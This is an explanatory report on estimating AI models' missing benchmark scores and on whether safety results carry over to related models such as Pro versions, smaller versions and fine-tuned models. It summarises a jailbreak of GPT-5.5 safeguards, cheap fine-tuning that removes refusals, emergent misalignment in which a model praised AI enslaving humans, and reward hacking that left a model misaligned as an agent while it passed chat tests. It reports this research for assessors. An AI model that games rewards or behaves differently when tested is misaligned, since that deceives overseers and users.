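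Readers can check whether saturation excuses a missing score. Strong models must already have scored near the top of the benchmark, and the developers of the current leading models must have stopped reporting it while still reporting harder tests of the same ability. MMLU and MATH-500 meet both conditions. GPQA Diamond did not in August 2026, because leading developers still published their scores on it. Saturation therefore doesn't explain why Agarwal and Jain found no GPQA Diamond scores for two other Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2. The models' developers may not have run the test, or may have run it and withheld the result.

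Saturation also doesn't explain most of the missing cybersecurity scores. Of the 11 general-purpose models in the comparison, only GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had published scores on any of the four cybersecurity benchmarks. On one of these, ExploitGym, the best published score was 35, even with six hours allowed. Because the other nine models had no published scores, a missing score can raise a 20% starting estimate to at most 24%. Agarwal and Jain rightly draw no conclusion about the cybersecurity ability of Indian models from the missing scores.

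## Predicting a missing score from other scores

When nearly every developer leaves out a test, the omission is weak evidence about any one model, but the model's scores on other tests may be strong evidence. For example, a model that did well in one mathematics contest will probably do well in the next. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) present BenchPress, a method that uses the known scores in a table of models and benchmarks to estimate every missing one. They assembled their table from public sources in May 2026. It covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%).

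### Why scores move together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects differ. For example, models that score higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, also tend to score higher on the AIME mathematics contest. Correlation measures how close the relationship between two sets of scores is to a straight line. It is 0 if there is no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 if the relationship is exact. For 127 of the 132 benchmarks with enough data, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found another benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85, ignoring the sign.

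Some of these correlations mean little. GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests how well AI agents gather information from the web, correlate at 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. All five are leading models, and the strongest overall tended to score highest on each test. With so few models, almost any two benchmarks would appear strongly correlated.

If a few underlying traits produce most of the correlations, a few numbers per model can summarise the whole table. The table's rank is how many numbers each model needs. In a rank-1 table, each score is the model's number multiplied by the benchmark's number. In a rank-2 table, each model and each benchmark has two numbers, and each score is the sum of two such products. No real table of scores fits such a pattern exactly, but a low-rank table may closely approximate it.

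To choose the rank, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some known scores, predicted them at several ranks and compared the errors. Rank 2 gave the smallest error. Higher ranks did worse, presumably because the extra numbers fitted noise. The result held when they removed the 17 newest models from the training data and predicted each one separately, so BenchPress's predictions didn't depend only on scores from a model's close relatives.

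In the parts of the table with no blanks, two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variation among models. This is weaker evidence than the test with hidden scores, because the complete parts are small. One of them has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors can reproduce any table of that size perfectly once each benchmark's average is subtracted.

The stronger of the two factors is general capability. Every benchmark loads on it with the same sign, and models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score highest on it. The other factor separates subjects, with coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whom Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite, had similarly found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

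### Filling a blank by hand

BenchPress fills the table in five steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to a logit, ln(s / (100 − s)). A score of 50% becomes 0, higher scores become positive and lower ones negative. Scores on other scales, such as the Codeforces programming rating, stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the models' scores spread). The result gives a model's distance from the average in standard deviations.
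3. Compute the offsets. A model's offset is how far its known scores lie above or below the overall average, and a benchmark's offset is how far its scores lie above or below that average.
4. Fit a rank-2 remainder to whatever the offsets leave unexplained.
5. Undo the standardisation and the logit to get back to a percentage.

For model m and benchmark b, the prediction before the last step is

overall average + offset of m + offset of b + (u₁ × v₁) + (u₂ × v₂)

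where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. Standardising has already brought every benchmark's average to zero, so the benchmark offset is zero at this point, and the benchmark's real average returns in step 5. To find the u's and v's, BenchPress holds the benchmark numbers fixed while it solves for the model numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. This procedure is called alternating least squares. A small penalty on large values keeps a handful of odd scores from producing extreme predictions, and BenchPress averages the results from ten random starting points.

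The simplest version uses only the offsets and can be worked out by hand. Suppose a model's one known score is 80%, on a benchmark where the average score (computed in logits and converted back) is 70%. The logits are ln(80/20) = 1.39 and ln(70/30) = 0.85, so the model's offset is +0.54. If the second benchmark has the same spread and an average of 50%, which is a logit of 0, the model's predicted logit there is 0.54. This converts to a score of 1 / (1 + e^−0.54), or 63%.

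The logit matters most near the ends of the scale. If the second benchmark had an average of 95%, adding the model's ten-point lead directly would give an impossible 105%, while adding 0.54 logits would give 97%. Standardisation matters when the spreads differ. If logits on the second benchmark were twice as spread out as on the first, the offset would double to 1.08 and the prediction would rise from 63% to 75%.

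The rank-2 remainder adjusts for a model's particular strengths. If the model were especially strong at coding and the second benchmark tested coding, the remainder might add 0.30 logits, which would raise the predicted score from 63% to 70%. One known score isn't enough to detect such a strength, so the remainder helps only when a model has several known scores.

### How large the errors are

In their main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from all the remaining scores. They repeated this with different random selections to obtain about 20,000 predictions. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, so half the predictions missed by more than that. The table compares BenchPress with other predictors under the same test.

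| Predictor | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average alone | 10.04 |
| The 2024 method of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto | 5.94 |
| GPT-5.5, with names hidden | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | 4.63 |
| GPT-5.5, with names shown | 3.50 |

BenchPress's error is therefore less than half that of a guess based only on the benchmark's difficulty. It also did well on an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, where its median error was 4.43 points. On scores from HELM, an academic leaderboard, its error was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for guessing each benchmark's median, so the improvement was smaller.

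Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) was an important forerunner. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, it condenses a fixed set of standard benchmarks into a few capability measures for each model, then fits a separate equation for each target. This works if nearly every model has scores on all the standard benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table was mostly blank, so they had to fill the gaps in the eight best-covered benchmarks before applying the method, and the comparison therefore favours BenchPress. They acknowledge that the older method is better suited to predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table.

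The GPT-5.5 comparison tests whether a language model can also predict hidden scores. For each one, GPT-5.5 received the target model's known scores and the results of the five most similar models. It did about as well as BenchPress when names were hidden and better when they were shown, though with names shown it may have remembered some of the published scores. A property that nobody has measured has no published scores to remember, so an error of 3.50 points is probably too optimistic.

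#### Predicting from a few known scores

An assessor who can run only a few tests can use BenchPress to choose them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos added benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the prediction error. With five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), the median error was 3.93 points. When they chose only from cheap benchmarks, it was 4.55 points.

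These figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error. They also counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If all 84 models had all five scores, 420 of the 2,604 errors would be zero by definition, and the reported median would be about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that were actually predicted.

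The same counting rule has a larger effect in the test that most resembles an assessor's task. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave BenchPress only the scores of earlier models, then revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores. The table gives the median error for all 27 models and for four of them.

| New model | Scores in the table | One revealed | Five revealed | Ten revealed |
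|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 (median) | – | 9.20 | 4.83 | 2.57 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so revealing ten leaves 11 to predict. The ten revealed scores count as zero errors, which makes the median of all 21 errors the smallest of the 11 real ones. The reported 0.5 points is therefore the error of BenchPress's best prediction for Grok 3 Beta, not its typical error. Counting revealed scores as zero errors matters much less for the three models with 65 or more scores, whose errors after ten revealed scores were 4.2 to 5.7 points. That range is a safer guide than 2.57. In any case, the error falls substantially between one known score and five, and an assessor with only one score should expect to miss by about nine points.

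#### Predicting which model is better

A buyer may only need to know which of two models would score higher. BenchPress correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of all pairs that were not tied. At least one score in each pair was a prediction, but the other could be a published figure. BenchPress was less reliable at identifying the top models. On a typical benchmark, its predicted top tenth included 72.4% of the models that were actually in the top tenth.

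### Which predictions to trust

BenchPress's accuracy differs about 40-fold between the models it predicts best and worst. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed different kinds of data from the table and checked whether the errors grew. They also compared the errors with features of the models and benchmarks.

A benchmark's scores are easier to predict when many models have been scored on it, the scores lie close together, and another benchmark's scores track them closely. A model's scores are easier to predict when many of them are already known and another model has similar scores. Predictions for new models improve when the table includes other recent models. Prediction errors were smaller for high-scoring models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

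Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category as the missing one, such as mathematics, made no detectable difference to the predictions. Removing models from the same developer had no clear effect either, although one of the two p-values (0.011) narrowly missed the researchers' threshold of 0.01. An assessor should therefore look for a benchmark whose scores have moved with the missing one across many models, rather than rely on a similar name or topic.

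Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined these signs into a risk score for each prediction. They also included the disagreement between prediction methods, since a cell on which several reasonable methods disagree is probably hard to predict. The risk score worked well as a filter, with a median error of 1.83 points among the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk.

The risk score also gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true score a stated share of the time. For a 90% interval, the researchers took cells with known scores, divided each error by its risk score, and found the value that 90% of these ratios were at or below. Multiplying a new cell's risk score by that value gives the distance from the prediction to each end of the interval.

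The resulting 90% intervals are about 27 points wide. An interval of that width around the 63% from the hand calculation would run from about 50% to 77%. That range would rule out a very poor or an excellent result, but a buyer who requires at least 60% would still have to run the test. Even the 80% intervals are nearly 20 points wide, so a single prediction can be off by much more than the median error of 4.6 points.

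### Other methods

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a running comparison of AI models, uses an item response model. Such models come from educational testing, where they make it possible to compare people who answered different questions. The equation with which Ho and colleagues compared reported and unreported benchmarks is of this kind. With C for a model's capability, and D and α for a benchmark's difficulty and slope, taking logits of both sides gives

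logit(score) = α(C − D)

This equation is equivalent to the offsets-only version of BenchPress. The capability number corresponds to the model's offset, the slope corresponds to the benchmark's spread, and there is no remainder for a model's particular strengths. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for GPT-4o. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the equation predicts 79% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-4o.

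One number per model is easier to interpret than three, and it fits fairly well. It explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures are for scores used to fit the equation, so predictions of unseen scores would probably be worse. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them, so a prediction for a strong new model on such a benchmark may be too low.

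A capability number can also help estimate something that costs more to measure than a benchmark score. Ho and colleagues used it to predict a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data.

All these methods need other models' scores on the missing test. If no model has taken the test, one option is to ask a language model to predict the score from a written description of the test alone. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) for this approach. It could give a rough estimate for a property that has never been measured in any model, but BenchPress's accuracy is not evidence that it works, because BenchPress relies on other models' scores on the test.

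Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, studied tables with very few scores. They ran 108 models that handle both images and text on 176 datasets, then hid part of the results. Their standard method, a relative of BenchPress, beat simpler ones when more than 10% of the scores were visible. Below that, it did worse than guessing the average, though adding facts about the models, such as their size and image-processing component, helped. They also used estimates of uncertainty to choose which tests to run next. Running the tests with the most uncertain predicted scores reduced errors much faster than choosing at random, so an assessor who can run only a few tests should start with those.

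Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues introduced MatrixFormer, a neural network that fills blanks in any table of numbers, in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (October 2026). They trained it on more than a million artificial tables with blanks in many patterns, so it can complete a new table without further training. One of their tests used an earlier BenchPress table with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. With up to 15 known scores per model, MatrixFormer's error was 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.18 for a simpler statistical method that did little better than guessing the average.

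An error of 0.91 standard deviations is still large. Saha and colleagues used the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to big misses, whereas a median does not reflect how large the worst half of the errors are. The two studies' figures are therefore not comparable, and MatrixFormer was not tested against the BenchPress predictor. On a complete table of results from the MMLU knowledge test, MatrixFormer did slightly worse than the simpler method.

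### Why hidden scores cannot reveal selective publication

Every accuracy figure for BenchPress comes from hiding published scores and predicting them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had no way to check predictions for scores that were never published. If developers withhold bad results, the missing scores will tend to be worse than the published ones, so the accuracy figures may not apply to them.

Selective publication can make a prediction method look more accurate while making its predictions worse. As an invented example, suppose that 100 models have identical scores on every test but one, and that on that test half would score 70% and half 50%. If developers publish at random, the published scores average about 60%, and a method that predicts 60% for every model is off by ten points on published and missing scores alike. Now suppose that developers publish all the 70% scores and none of the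 50% scores. The method learns to predict 70% for every model. It makes no error when researchers test it by hiding published scores, but it is off by 20 points on every missing score.

The problem is general. Write s for the missing score and x for a model's other scores, and let p be the share of models with those other scores that have a published result. Then

average of s given x = p × (average among published) + (1 − p) × (average among blanks)

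The table gives p and the average of the published scores, but it is consistent with any possible average for the missing scores. No method can recover that average from the published scores alone, however well it predicts the published scores. The 90% intervals have the same weakness because the researchers set their width using published scores.

Saha and colleagues measured how much this can increase error, although they used ordinary data tables rather than AI scores. They hid about 40% of the values in 42 small datasets. MatrixFormer's error was 0.86 when values were hidden at random and 1.95 when the chance of hiding a value depended on the value itself. The error of SoftImpute, the low-rank method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used to choose rank 2, rose from 1.01 to 3.37. Part of the increase comes from the scale, because Saha and colleagues divided the errors by the spread of the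 hidden values, which can be narrow when those values are all high or all low. MatrixFormer's error may have risen less because its training included value-dependent blanks, but that training didn't solve the problem.

Strong correlations between benchmarks limit the bias from selective reporting, because withholding a score conceals little if the model's other scores nearly determine it. A prediction for a mathematics contest therefore deserves more trust than one for a test with no closely correlated benchmark. But researchers estimate these correlations from published scores, so this argument assumes that the same correlations hold for unpublished ones.

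Checking predictions for the blanks requires evidence from outside the table. Someone can test a sample of models whose developers published nothing and compare the results with the predictions. Zhao and colleagues ran the models themselves, so their hidden scores did not depend on what developers had chosen to publish. However, they hid scores at random, so their study doesn't show what happens when developers publish only good results. A better test would start with the same kind of complete table, hide mainly the low scores, and check the predictions against them.

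Without such evidence, an assessor can still test how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. In the hand calculation, the predicted logit was 0.54, or 63%. If models with unpublished scores do half a logit worse than their other results suggest, the prediction falls to 51%, and if they do a full logit worse, to 39%. A buyer who would accept the model at 39% doesn't need to worry about selective publication of that size, but one who needs 60% should treat the score as unknown.

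### Mixed test conditions

Developers also produce their published scores using different prompts, computing effort and benchmark software. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, rerunning the same test can change a score by one to three points, and changing the software can change it by more than five. When sources disagreed, they gave first priority to the developer's release announcement and last priority to independent leaderboards. The paper gives inconsistent figures for where the scores in its table come from. In one place, about half come from outside the model's developer, and in another, about four in five come from the developer's own materials.

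A BenchPress prediction therefore estimates the score that would probably be reported publicly, which may be higher than an independent tester would find. This means it is not directly comparable to a result from a controlled test. A model that scored 60% in an independent test may be no worse than one with a predicted score of 65%.

### Safety and propensities

BenchPress offers very little evidence about safety. It labels only one of its 133 benchmarks as a safety test, a score from a collection called OLMES. That score's strongest correlation with any other benchmark is 0.62, the lowest of the 133, while the median benchmark's strongest correlation is 0.97. The closest match is HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, which accounts for less than 40% of the variation in the safety score.

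A few other benchmarks measure what a model tends to do. Five cover hallucination and factual accuracy, and one, Bullshit-Bench, records how often a model clearly pushes back. Two of the five, LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects, predict each other almost perfectly, but they are parts of the same test, so anyone who had run one would already have measured much the same propensity. FACTS Grounding, another of the five, and the OLMES safety score are among the benchmarks most weakly connected to general capability.

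Propensities are plausibly only weakly connected to other scores, because a developer can change how often a model refuses dangerous requests without changing how good it is at mathematics. Dangerous capabilities may be easier to predict, because technical skills, such as the cybersecurity skill measured by CyberGym in the table, usually improve along with others. One safety score is too few to show that safety is unpredictable in general, but it gives an assessor no reason to apply the 4.6-point median error to a safety property.

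Even an error of five percentage points could be too large. If a model's predicted score on a coding test is 60% and the true score is 55%, few buyers would change their minds. But if its predicted rate of refusing dangerous requests is 99% and the true rate is 94%, it complies with six dangerous requests in a hundred instead of one.

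## Carrying a safety result over from a related model

Predicting a score from a table takes results for many models. Often an assessor has only one useful result, from another version of the same model, and has to judge the untested version from that. This is related-model inference, and it rests on three premises:

1. Someone tested model A for the property.
2. Model B differs from A in known ways.
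3. Those differences do not affect the property, or affect it too little to change the decision.

A's system card can establish the first premise, but readers can establish the second only if the developer discloses what changed. The third is usually the weakest, because tests of A alone cannot show the effect of a change.

The third premise, like a predicted score, needs more evidence when A's result is close to the buyer's threshold, because a small difference could reverse the decision.

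The table lists the differences to check. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.

| Difference | What the assessor should find out |
|---|---|
| Weights | Whether B is the same trained model, or a new or smaller one with a similar name |
| Fine-tuning | Whether anyone trained A further to make B, on what data, and what they retested |
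| Compression | Whether the provider runs a reduced copy of the model, and how much smaller it is |
| Computing effort | How long B works on each answer, and how many attempts it makes |
| Tools | Whether B can browse, run code or act on other systems when A could not |
| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and standing instructions applied in A's test and apply to B |
| Users | Whether B's users make requests like those in A's test |

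One product name can cover several related models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. A safety result for the reasoning model therefore applies to only some of the answers a ChatGPT user receives.

Safeguards can change shortly before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took six hours to develop a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The institute's result therefore applies to an earlier configuration. The evidence for the released configuration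 is OpenAI's statement that it blocked the serious cyber jailbreaks found in other test campaigns.

The last row is hard to check before release, because a new model has no users yet. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer conversations that people had held with its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and estimated from the answers how often GPT-5.5 would produce prohibited content. The company warned that usage changes over time and that these estimates sometimes have significant biases.

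### OpenAI's Pro versions

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its reasoning models, which use more computation for each answer. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described the Pro version as the standard reasoning model run with "parallel test time compute", meaning it works on several attempts at once. OpenAI called the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun those tests.

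OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran those tests on Pro as well, because the standard model was close to the "High" capability threshold and parallel attempts can raise scores. A model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI was already treating both versions as High as a precaution, so the classification did not depend on the extra results.

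Parallel attempts explain the exception. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the system makes eight of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the system can recognise a correct attempt, its score rises from 10% to 57% without any change to the weights. In practice, the gain is smaller because attempts resemble each other and the system sometimes picks a wrong one.

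Whether a propensity rises, falls or stays the same depends on how the system chooses among its eight attempts. If 1% of attempts contain a prohibited answer and the system picks one at random, the rate stays at 1%. A system that always preferred the prohibited answer, perhaps because it was the most detailed, would raise the rate to 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. A system that screened out prohibited answers would reduce it almost to zero. OpenAI's description of the setting omits the selection rule, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies.

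Some evidence suggests that extra effort makes a model harder to attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports that many attacks on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, with some exceptions. But the researchers lengthened the reasoning in a single attempt, so the finding may not apply to parallel attempts.

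In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI again called the standard model's results strong proxies for Pro's, but said it tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was about six times the standard model's, but well below the 30-point jump that OpenAI had decided in advance would need further investigation.

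A second test, on the practical know-how involved in making biological weapons, had an expert baseline of 80%. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.5 scored below the baseline and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. An assessor who carried over the standard model's result would have wrongly concluded that Pro scored below the experts. The margin is small, and this test alone did not determine the model's risk rating, but it shows why a test with a result near a threshold needs to be repeated on the related model.

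### The missing results for GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. It published scores for Pro on several capability benchmarks, but the text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) never mentions Pro. OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-5.4 mini twelve days later and revised the card again in April, still without mentioning Pro. The introduction to the card for the previous generation, GPT-5.2, likewise names only the Instant and Thinking versions (OpenAI, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

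Two outside researchers drew attention to the omission that March. They had noticed it after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake, instead of on GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro scores were noticeably higher, and they could find no published safety results to compare them with. They first described GPT-5.4 Pro as a leading model released without any public safety tests. A reader then quoted OpenAI's explanation for o3-pro, a 2025 model that also had no card of its own. The researchers replied with the "strong proxies" passage from the GPT-5 card and corrected their post to say that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it, and that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. They still wanted independent tests, because outsiders could not tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro should have had the same biological tests as GPT-5's Pro version, or whether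 OpenAI had run them privately.

For o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that a *system* card exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that o3-pro's results were presumably different and that he wanted to see them on the charts.

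A defender of OpenAI could reply that anyone can imitate Pro by sending the standard model the same question many times and asking it to choose the best answer. If the standard model is safe to release even to people who do this, Pro adds no new danger. This argument is sound if the standard model's tests covered such use, but OpenAI states in the GPT-5.4 card that its test results are a lower bound, and that longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more than the tests did.

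In OpenAI's hacking challenges, the model got credit if any of 12 attempts succeeded, and in the simulated networks it passed if any of 16 did. These scores already include much of what parallel attempts could add. But three of the four biological tests measured success on a single attempt, so an assessor should be more cautious about applying those results to GPT-5.4 Pro.

OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity. If Pro had the same safeguards, a moderately higher score would probably not have changed how OpenAI handled it. The two researchers themselves thought a catastrophe highly unlikely because of those safeguards. The "strong proxies" inference was therefore reasonable for many of the tests. But OpenAI did not state it for GPT-5.4 Pro at release, so readers could not tell whether the company had relied on it. Seven weeks later, the GPT-5.5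 card included the inference and some separate results for Pro.

### A laboratory trial and a smaller model

In the appendix on GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI concluded that the model was not High in biology because its biological capabilities were closely comparable to those of GPT-5, which OpenAI had decided was not High either. OpenAI had originally treated GPT-5 as High, but changed its view after a later randomised trial. Novices in the trial had either internet access alone or internet access plus language models, and attempted virology tasks in a physical laboratory. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

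The second step relies on four benchmarks. OpenAI had tested GPT-5 with few restrictions, but mini had been through safety training and refused some questions. The last column therefore shows mini's score with every refusal counted as a success, which is deliberately cautious.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Mini, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.91% | 46.5% | 47.0% |
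| Troubleshooting published protocols | 36.73% | 33.64% | 34.24% |
| Practical know-how | 74.33% | 71.67% | 77.77% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 32.75% | 31.91% | 33.11% |

Mini scores below GPT-5 on three of the four tests as OpenAI first scored them, but above it on three of the four under the cautious assumption. The differences are small except on the virology test, where mini leads by about five points under both scoring methods. That test is the most relevant of the four because the laboratory trial was about virology.

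The first step is uncertain too. Participants used models from several companies, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. In a pooled estimate, the language-model group performed 1.42 times as well as the other group, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, but did not rule out a doubling in performance. OpenAI acknowledged several of these limitations and judged that they did not change the conclusion.

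The trial paper concludes that benchmarks are a poor guide to how much a model helps in a real laboratory. If so, similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that mini and GPT-5 would help novices about equally. The trial therefore supports a claim about mini less strongly than a claim about the models that participants used. The conclusion about mini may still be right, and OpenAI gave mini full safety training in any case.

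### The European rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for inferring a model's safety from results on a related model. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

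The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets a developer do less for a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model may qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
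- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

As an exception to the first condition, a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, if nobody has reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. But those grounds may be missing only because nobody has looked closely for a particular risk. The inference then lacks its first premise, that model A was tested.

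The new model must also meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the model's scores on relevant, up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Third, there must be no known difference between the models, for example in design, tendencies or safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other reason to think the risk has increased. The developer must allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information.

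Samwald and colleagues also allow developers to disregard minor increases in capability that produce no material increase in risk. OpenAI made its argument about GPT-5.4 mini under its own framework. To make the same comparison under the code, the company would have to explain why mini's lead of about five points in virology was minor or made no material difference to the risk. Even when two versions have the same weights, the code requires the developer to run at least the light benchmarks on the new one.

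If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer does not need to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months. It does not have to publish a summary of the model's safety report, and if all its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

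The developer must still explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. That report is not public, so outsiders may see neither the justification nor a summary. If a signatory has published no safety summary for a model, it may have relied on this rule.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the work it had skipped. The new model can apparently stay on sale in the meantime, although the code's general duty to keep risks acceptable still applies.

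### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Customers and outside developers often fine-tune a model for their own purposes, and the result usually has no system card. Early evidence against carrying over the original model's safety results came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of harmful test instructions the model fully carried out rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

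Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful content, also raised the share of harmful responses from about 5% to over 30%. This result matters more for an assessor, because a company that trains a model on its own customer-service records has no reason to suspect that it has weakened the safeguards. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, so these percentages are not estimates for current ones.

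Qi and colleagues offered an explanation the following year in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, such as the opening of a refusal. If an answer starts without a refusal, the model tends to continue with the harmful content. Fine-tuning changes the opening words more than the later ones, so a small amount of training can remove much of the protection.

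The damage from fine-tuning depends partly on the training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim, Kwak and colleagues reduced the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by choosing better settings, such as the size of each training step, without making the model less useful. They identified unsafe answers by keyword search, which is a rough measure. Their result suggests that much of a model's safety can survive fine-tuning on harmless data, but a buyer would need to know the settings or retest the model.

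#### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as answers praising the enslavement of humans by AI. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

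Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. The assistant's apparent intentions therefore seem to have mattered more than the code itself. The misaligned model also refused harmful requests more often than a model deliberately trained to comply with them, so an assessor who tested only refusals could have missed the problem.

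Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the effect by fine-tuning models with as few as half a billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning in a model's history therefore isn't enough to show that the model is unsafe, because later training may have repaired it.

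In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversational tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. The good result for the chatbot did not carry over to the agent, even though both used the same weights.

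### Compression

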